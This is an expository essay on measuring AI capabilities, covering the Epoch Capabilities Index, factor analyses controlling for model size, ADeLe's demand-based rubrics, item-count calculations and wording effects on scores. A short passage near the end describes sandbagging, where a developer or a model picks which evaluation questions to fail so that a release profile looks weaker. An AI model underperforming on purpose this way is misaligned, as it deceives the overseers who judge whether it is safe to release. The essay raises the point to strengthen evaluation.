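If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a single number may be enough for many purposes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

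expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) together, from the scores alone.

The index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks are linked by other models tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 60% on benchmark A and a new one scores 70% on benchmark B. If a third model scored 95% on A but 30% on B, then B is much harder, and the new model is probably far stronger than the old one. Epoch AI fits all such overlapping scores at once, so it can follow progress over periods in which every individual benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

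Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range of capability. A model's estimated capability must rise by about 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and by about 35 points on WeirdML.

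The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. A value like 145 means little by itself, so Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark.

The case for a single scale is that scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This is good convergent evidence but weak discriminant evidence, because a mathematics benchmark typically correlates only slightly more with other mathematics benchmarks than with benchmarks in other subjects. Some of the correlation is due to time. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost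 any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period will correlate whatever they measure.

Epoch AI also produces separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which partly addresses the complaint that a single number leaves out too much. In 2026 it built a cybersecurity index from about fifteen benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting software flaws.

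Equal steps on the index need not be equal gains in capability. The forum post *General capability* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing on both scales comes from a modelling assumption. For ECI, the assumption is that expected scores follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Researchers also design new benchmarks in response to what current models can and can't do, so the benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure.

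### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic uses the index to look for acceleration in AI progress. Its own version, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few models and evaluations link the internal results to the public ones.

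Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's level precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores over time and another to its later models' scores, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the break. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was doubling the speed of its research, and the range includes 2. It concluded that AI was not, mainly because of other evidence, including interviews with the researchers behind the advances. The index is useful for noticing a change but too imprecise to measure its size. Anthropic still reports it in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

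### Separating size from capability

Model size can make unrelated benchmarks correlate, so it may explain part of the general factor. If skills at spelling and logic each correlate with size at 0.7, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), and this correlation will appear in a factor analysis as a shared ability.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns examines this possibility with data on 4,395 open models from the leaderboard. The tests are 19 multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks difficult for earlier language models. They include detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, so size explains only some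 of the agreement.

An ordinary factor analysis of these scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. A curve based on model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for size, and suspects the same of the general factors in earlier studies.

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size or the computing power used to train it. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which predict performance from capabilities inferred from benchmark scores. They reduced the scores of 77 models to three principal components, treated these as the capabilities, and used them to predict results on harder tasks. When they used data from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform, their predictions were more accurate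 than those based on size or computing power.

Principal component analysis does not account for measurement error. Factor analysis sets aside variation peculiar to one test, whereas principal components describe all the variation in the scores, including any caused by confusing instructions or a wrong answer key. A capability inferred this way may therefore partly reflect quirks of the benchmarks. As in factor analysis, the largest component is also likely to reflect model size.

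Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loadings × capabilities + error

The remainder lets models of the same size differ in capability, and the error term lets a score differ from what the capabilities predict. Kearns also converts the scores to a logistic scale and allows for guessing, because scores flatten near the top and bottom.

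The table compares versions with and without size, both on the logistic scale. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards a statistical model for making the observed scores likely and penalises it for each extra parameter:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
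| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

Including each AI model's size in the analysis improves the AIC but makes the other two measures slightly worse. The improvement is unsurprising because size helps predict scores, and it doesn't prove that the general factor was an illusion.

Kearns also points out that the dominant factor disappears in the structured model, where the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But the version without size gives nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) once the scores are on the logistic scale. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the logistic conversion, so there is less support than the thesis suggests for the claim that accounting for size removes the general factor.

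To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing subtask. Kearns then predicted the top 20% of models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. Both capability-based methods did much better than size, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and it would do so on at least that many about 18% of the time if each subtask were a coin flip. One subtask, about the order of events, accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error between the two methods.

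The structured model is a reasonable way to include size in a factor analysis, but these results don't establish that it identifies capabilities more accurately. All the tests are multiple-choice, and Kearns acknowledges that the data can't show what causes the scores. Developers of leading commercial models often keep model size secret, so an evaluator of those models would need a substitute, such as an estimate of training computation.

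### Fixed scales and moving scales

Demand-based evaluators can profile a model from its own results, on scales they fix in advance. The ADeLe Team objects that ECI's scale instead depends on the other models and benchmarks, which change every few months. Fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 doesn't remove this dependence, because new data can still move every other model relative to them.

Defenders of population-based methods can reply that item response theory was designed to avoid this dependence on the choice of benchmarks. If one dimension governed performance on every benchmark and the logistic formula were right, a model's estimated capability would be about the same whichever benchmarks were used, and more data would only make the estimate more precise. Suppose instead that one model is strong at programming and weak at vision, and another is the reverse. They tie on an index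 with equal numbers of programming and vision benchmarks, but if most of the benchmarks added next year test programming, the first will score higher although neither model has changed. Such a shift is a useful sign that one dimension is not enough. Demand-based estimates can also change with the mix of items, as ADeLe's do when a larger share of science questions require logic, but this may not be detectable from a single model's results.

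The ADeLe Team also find it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. These claims conflict less than they seem. A first component that explains half of the variation leaves the other half unexplained, and a weakness in one model may matter a great deal to its users while hardly affecting correlations across hundreds of models. A general index is therefore a poor guide to an individual model's weaknesses, even if it ranks models well overall.

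The main objection to lists chosen in advance is that naming 18 capabilities doesn't make them distinct. If two of them rise together in every model, an evaluator gains nothing by reporting both. Proponents of demand-based evaluation can answer that correlated capabilities may still be distinct. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but they are different traits. In Epoch AI's contingent world, the capabilities of language models would correlate for a similar reason, and the distinction would start to matter as soon as a developer stopped paying to improve one of them.

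The ADeLe Team concede that the initial choice of capabilities is not that important, as long as researchers test how well the chosen scales predict each model's results and keep the relevant ones. This is a sensible way to choose a working list, though it doesn't prove that the list names the capabilities models really have.

### How one method could check the other

Evaluators could factor-analyse the demand-based profiles of several hundred models, measured on the same scales, to see which capability levels rise and fall together among models of similar size and age. If logical and quantitative reasoning still correlated at 0.98, they could merge the two scales or look for models whose levels on the two differ. They would need to measure each capability with its own items, because a shared item can make two levels correlate even if the capabilities are distinct.

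The demands of a benchmark's items could explain the difficulty that ECI estimates for it. To test this, researchers could grade a new benchmark's items for their demands, predict its difficulty before any model takes it, and compare the prediction with the value Epoch AI later calculates from scores. If the benchmark proved much harder than predicted, the list of demands would probably be incomplete. Vision may be one missing demand. Benchmarks that require it have some of the largest weights on the Claudiness component, but ADeLe's scales were written for text and don't include it.

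Correlations alone can't show whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right, however many models they cover. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general dimension, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data. A developer could run a more direct test by training copies of one model on material for a single capability, such as spatial reasoning, and measuring every capability before and after. If only the trained capability improved, that would be strong evidence that it is separate, even if it had always risen with the others across models.

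## The trade-offs in building tests on task demands

An experiment that trains copies of a model on one capability needs a test that measures every capability well, and such a test is expensive to build. Improving the test in one respect usually makes it worse in another. For example, using exact units narrows the range of tasks it can cover, and each added capability leaves fewer items for the others. Evaluators face five such trade-offs, and researchers have measured the size of some of them.

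### Exact units or wide scope

A navigation capability of 20 metres means the same thing in every laboratory, and a program can generate items at 50 or 500 metres without human judgement. But metres apply only to tasks that involve movement. ADeLe's rubrics put questions about law, chemistry and dates on the same 18 scales, so an evaluator can compare items from 63 very different tasks.

Using a rubric loses information about the distance between levels. Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, like length in metres, on which both differences and ratios are meaningful. But their supplement cites psychometricians who doubt that scores inferred from test answers can form such a scale. If we squared every level and adjusted the curve to match, the curve would fit the answers equally well, but capabilities of 2 and 4 would become 4 and 16. The stronger model would then be rated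 four times as capable as the weaker one instead of twice, although neither model had changed. The loss can be large because, according to estimates by Romero and colleagues, one level is a far bigger step on some scales than on others.

Human completion time is a partial compromise, since it has an exact unit and applies to most kinds of work. ADeLe's volume scale already uses it, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the length of a text in words could help grade attention and scan. Adding a count or time to a rubric where one is available would make the rubric somewhat more precise without narrowing its scope. The evaluator would still have to check that the measure predicts failure on every kind of task the rubric covers.

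### Expert modelling or automation

Whoever builds a measurement layout has to understand the task well enough to list its demands and decide how they combine. Burden and colleagues say the biggest challenge of their method is that it needs this knowledge and carefully built test batteries. Zhou and colleagues say such models are hard to scale because they rely on experts in the same way.

Automation saves a great deal of labour. GPT-4o produced ADeLe's 289,944 grades, which would take a person about 4,800 hours, or nearly three working years, at one minute per grade. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a new benchmark now takes an expert several hours to a few days, mostly to prepare the data and interpret the results. Running a new model on the battery takes a few hours of graphics-processor time for a small model and hundreds or thousands of hours for a large one. A random forest then learns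 how the demands combine, so nobody has to choose linking functions.

Experts now do much of their work before grading begins. A team from several disciplines had to write and test the 18 rubrics before GPT-4o could apply them, and that effort is worthwhile only if other evaluators reuse the rubrics. People checked only about 0.3% of the grades.

Errors also spread differently under the two approaches. An expert can leave out a feature that matters, as Team B did with task type in the object-permanence test, but this damages only that test. A fault in a shared rubric or its grader affects every benchmark graded with it, and adding items doesn't remove it. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the questions it had graded differently from people. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the scales, which is reassuring, but individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With only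 50 items per scale, it is hard to tell how much of that range is due to chance.

A sensible approach is for a model to grade every item and for experts to regrade a random sample, plus any items that an important conclusion depends on. For example, if a claim rests on the 48 items at level 5 for volume, an expert can read all 48.

### More capabilities or firmer estimates

A profile with 18 capabilities tells a reader more than one with three, provided that the test has enough items to measure them. Fisher information, a measure of how much one result narrows down an unknown quantity, shows how many items that takes. For an item with one demand and a logistic curve of slope one,

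information = P(1 − P)

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

where P is the chance of success. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, use the same quantity to pick the next question in an adaptive test, which chooses questions according to the answers so far.

An item whose demand equals the model's capability gives 0.25 units of information, the maximum. A hundred such items give 25 units and a standard error of 0.2, so the evaluator knows the capability to within about 0.4 levels either way. Items three levels too easy or too hard give only 0.045 units each, so the same precision would take more than 550 of them.

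Now suppose that success also requires another capability. If p and q are the chances of meeting the two demands, the chance of success is pq. The information about the capability behind p is the square of the curve's slope divided by pq(1 − pq), which works out as

information = p(1 − p)²q / (1 − pq)

With both capabilities at their midpoints, this is 0.083, a third of what it was. The evaluator needs about 300 items instead of 100, even if the other capability is already known exactly, because a failure may now be due to either of them. The table keeps p at 50% and varies the chance of meeting all the other demands:

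| Chance of meeting the other demands | Example | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One other demand, very easy | 0.245 | 102 |
| 95% | One other demand, easy | 0.226 | 111 |
| 80% | One other demand, fairly easy | 0.167 | 150 |
| 50% | One other capability at its midpoint | 0.083 | 300 |
| 25% | Two others at their midpoints | 0.036 | 700 |
| 1.6% | Six others at their midpoints | 0.002 | 12,700 |

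If both capabilities are unknown and every item has the same two demands, adding items cannot separate the two capabilities, because the success rate measures only the product of the rates at which the model meets each demand. A success rate of 25% could come from a model that meets each demand half the time, or from one that meets one demand 90% of the time and the other 28% of the time.

An evaluator can fix this by making one demand easy while testing the other. If the model meets the second demand 95% of the time on one set of 114 items, and the first demand 95% of the time on another 114, the evaluator can estimate both capabilities with a standard error of 0.2. The two sets total 228 items, fewer than the 300 mixed items for one capability. Burden and colleagues recommend a similar strategy, inferring each capability from a subset of tasks before moving on to tasks with more complicated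 dependencies.

Existing benchmarks rarely contain items that isolate one demand. Zhou and colleagues struggled to find questions with a high level of one demand and none of the others, and keeping only those would have meant discarding most of their battery. Anyone who wants to measure many capabilities therefore has to write new items or accept wide margins of error.

The calculation assumes that the list of demands is complete and that results are independent. Halving the slope quadruples the number of items needed, because information rises with the square of the slope.

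Removing items with similar demands to shorten a test can make its results less precise, because even items with identical demands each give a result that reduces the standard error. Zhou and colleagues offer a light version of ADeLe with 6,179 items instead of 16,108, made by randomly removing 90% of the items whose demands closely matched those of their neighbours. The profiles of the 15 models stayed much the same, but if every item were equally informative, the cut would make standard errors about 60% larger. The actual loss of precision is probably smaller because the cut fell on the demand levels with the most items.

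### Controlled items or realistic tasks

Changing one demand at a time makes failures easier to explain, but real work usually combines many demands, so the results may not carry over to it. A realistic task gives more direct evidence about deployment, but if a model fails to book a business trip, any of a dozen demands may have caused the failure.

The conflict is sharpest for agents with tools, because a tool changes the demands on the model. Suppose a model gets long multiplications right 10% of the time unaided and 99% of the time with a calculator, and it calls the calculator correctly on 80% of items. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 81%. Adding digits now makes little difference. The model instead has to notice that it needs the calculator, enter the right numbers and read the result, and a rubric for quantitative reasoning covers none of these skills. An evaluator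 should therefore rate each item's demands given the available tools and report a separate profile for the model with its tools.

The demands of a long task may not be fixed in advance. Carro and colleagues distinguish evaluations in which a person dictates the intermediate steps from those in which the system chooses them. Suppose two agents have to find a fault in a program. One reads 40 files, and the other writes a short test that leads it straight to the right file. The first agent's approach demands much more attention. Grading the record of its steps would help explain a failure, but the grades couldn't be used to predict success beforehand because they depend on what the agent did. If the evaluator dictates the steps instead, the demands are fixed but the test no longer measures planning.

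Agents also differ in how much computation they spend. Jo and Wilson adapt a model of response times from psychology:

log T = τ + φζ + system effects + noise

T is the computation a model uses on an item, measured for example in tokens. τ is how much effort the item tends to require, ζ is how much computation the model tends to use, and φ is how strongly the model's tendency affects this item. System effects include hardware and server load. Although the formula was proposed without being tested, it distinguishes between two agents that have the same success rate but use 10,000 and a million tokens per task. A budget of 100,000 tokens per task would not change the first agent's score but could greatly lower the second's.

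There is little evidence on how much realism tests lose by using controlled items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ADeLe contains few tasks that require interaction or adaptive decisions, so its results provide little evidence of how well a profile predicts an agent's success. An evaluator can measure the loss directly by building a profile from controlled items and using it to predict results on a few dozen realistic tasks. If the profile predicts a 70% success rate and the agent achieves 40%, the realistic tasks probably have demands that the controlled items lack.

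### Readable models or accurate predictions

A random forest can predict failures well, but nobody can easily read the reasons from its many decision trees. Zhou and colleagues tested how much accuracy simpler predictors lose. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
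| Random forest, the same scales merged into 11 groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Random forest, six most important scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Logistic regression, 18 demands and unguessability | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |

Using fewer scales reduces predictive accuracy surprisingly little, especially on new benchmarks. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the six scales (unguessability, calibrating knowns and unknowns, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information) for their importance on these same benchmarks, which makes the result look better than it should. Which scales matter most also depends on the models. Logical reasoning and volume are among the ten most important scales for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for the small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A scale can also add little to prediction simply because few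 items in the battery rate high on it, as with spatial reasoning.

Logistic regression gives each demand a single weight that anyone can inspect. On new benchmarks, using it lowers the AUROC only slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.83 to 0.81, but much more for o1, the strongest model in the study, from 0.71 to 0.61.

The most readable option is the formula that Zhou and colleagues used to predict success straight from a capability profile. In full, it is

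S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + ... + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Each a is a capability, each d is the matching demand, g is the chance of guessing correctly and σ is the logistic curve. The parameter r works like the compensatory parameter in the formula for job suitability. The smaller r is, the more a single badly unmet demand lowers S. The ranking was best with r at 0.25, but on familiar tasks its AUROC was still about 0.08 below the random forest's.

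That drawback looks partly avoidable, because the formula treats guessing as another requirement. With r at 0.25, a model certain to meet all 18 demands gets a predicted success rate of 94% on a four-option question but only 81% on an open question that nobody could guess. Guessing should matter only when the model can't solve the question. Replacing the last term with a separate correction for guessing would keep the formula readable and would probably improve its predicted probabilities.

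### When another taxonomy predicts as well

Zhou and colleagues also compared ADeLe with other ways of describing a question. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, has six levels of learning goal, from knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's has six kinds of work that people ask of language models, such as summarising and technical assistance. The simplest alternative asks GPT-4o how difficult a question is on a scale from 1 to 5. All the predictors are random forests:

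| Description of the question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Bloom and difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang and difficulty rating | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

(Two captions in the supplement seem to swap new tasks and new benchmarks. The table follows the ADeLe figures that each caption gives for comparison.)

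ADeLe predicts best in every column, but the alternatives have fewer inputs, and none includes unguessability, one of the most useful. A fairer comparison would give every taxonomy that score and a similar number of scales. On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating achieves four fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing, so most of what ADeLe predicts there could come from general difficulty, without any distinction between capabilities.

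If a rival predicted as well as ADeLe, the scales would still be useful, but their accuracy would no longer be a reason to prefer these capabilities to the rival's. Two taxonomies can even make identical predictions. Suppose one predictor adds demands A and B with weights of −0.5 and −0.3, and another adds their sum and their difference with weights of −0.4 and −0.1. They agree on every item, because

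−0.4(A + B) − 0.1(A − B) = −0.5A − 0.3B

but they describe the model in terms of different capabilities. No test item can decide between them. A change in the model might. If training on material for A improved results on items that require A and left the rest unchanged, A and B would be the better description. Where two taxonomies are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular items, evaluators have an easier option, which is to write more items of the kind they disagree about.

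### The case for an explicit theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that every reported score is an inference about capability and that researchers should state the theory behind it. Averaging a model's answers already assumes one, called classical test theory, in which a score is a true level plus random error that averages out to zero. They object that many of a model's errors are systematic, and write its score on question i as

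score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + ... + error

θᵢ is the model's true level on the question. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording x, by settings h such as the sampling temperature, and by the context c, such as a system prompt.

Their formal argument assumes that the effects of wording on the score average out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. But a benchmark contains only one phrasing. If the true level is 0.70 and that phrasing lowers the score by 0.15, the score settles at 0.55 however often the question is repeated, and the evaluator can't tell from the data whether the true level is 0.70 or 0.55.

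Adding questions reduces the error if the shifts are unrelated from one question to the next. Shifts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points would typically average out to less than one point over 500 questions. But the same people usually write the whole benchmark, and if their style lowers a model's score by five points on every question, the average will be five points too low however many questions they write.

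Jo and Wilson recommend testing several phrasings of each question. They claim to prove that this reduces the bias if the new phrasings are closer to the natural ones than the original was. This claim seems slightly too strong, because closeness limits how large the bias can be but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. The shifts in a poor set of phrasings might cancel out, leaving little bias. Nobody can observe all the natural phrasings, so the assumption that shifts average to zero is best read as defining capability as average success over the ways people would naturally ask the question.

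To measure the effect, they gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and recommending films, with 20 variants of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the variants by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model and the task. Sampling noise would account for only one or two points. In the test of causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording but lost to it on the variants. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were mostly under eight points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA.

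Another of their figures is much weaker evidence. They report that results on single questions deviate from the question's average by 10 to 50 points across phrasings. But each variant seems to have been run once and marked right or wrong, so a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly would show a deviation of about 50 points even if wording had no effect.

Demand-based methods are exposed to the same problem. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar phrasings would usually receive the same demand levels even if they led to different answers. With a slope of one, a wording that lowers success from 50% to 35% lowers the estimated capability by about 0.6 levels. That drop is three times the standard error from 100 well-chosen items, and adding more items in the same style would not reduce the drop.

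Jo and Wilson suggest using at least three phrasings per question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. They also propose an Evaluation Card, on which researchers report what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they accounted for, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. Demand-based tests make the meaning of a higher score clearer than most benchmarks do, because a capability level corresponds to a stated success rate at a stated level of demand. Researchers still need to do more to show whether conclusions from these tests hold under other theories.

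The same experiment shows why that matters. One theory assumed that a model needs every relevant skill to answer a question correctly, so poor film recommendations lowered its social reasoning score. Another added world knowledge to the relevant skills, which explained some of those failures, and the same answers then gave the models markedly higher social reasoning scores. Jo and Wilson did not test which theory better predicts answers to new questions. Builders of measurement layouts can run that test, and should report any capability level that changes substantially when they add a plausible capability or change the rule for combining capabilities.

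Some researchers may find all this unnecessary for a benchmark that only has to guide development or predict results in use. Jo and Wilson accept such benchmarks, but point out that people often reuse the scores later to make claims about progress or safety. The theory is important for those later claims, and writing it down at the start takes little effort.

### Which choice suits which purpose

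| Purpose | Demands | Items | Way of predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model for one fixed job | None | Random sample of the job's own tasks | Average success rate |
| Decide which requests to send to a model | Many, graded automatically | Past requests with known results | Random forest |
| Find out why a model fails | Two or three, in exact units if possible | Controlled, with one demand changed at a time | Separate curves or a measurement layout |
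| Compare models over several years | Exact units, or rubrics with a fixed grader | Secret, with room above today's models | Capability levels |
| Judge whether a model is safe to release | A few, chosen by experts | Controlled items and realistic tasks with tools | Readable formula, checked against a random forest |

A company that routes requests between models mainly needs accurate predictions, so it can use a random forest and ignore whether the capabilities are real. The company should retrain the forest when new kinds of requests arrive, because the forest predicts less accurately on unfamiliar benchmarks. A developer who wants to fix a weakness needs the right explanation for it, and a few controlled test items will often help more than a profile with 18 numbers.

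Decisions about release need the most care, because underestimating a model's abilities may be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a model should fail, producing a believable profile of a weaker model. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a model could still grade the demands of a new question and decide whether to fail it. Evaluators should therefore also test the model on realistic tasks where it has a reason to do well, with the best tools a user could give it.

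The most important choice for anyone with a budget of a few hundred queries is how many capabilities to measure. A test of that size can measure two or three reasonably well if the other demands are easy. If it tried to measure ten, it would produce a detailed profile, but the differences between the scores could easily be due to chance.
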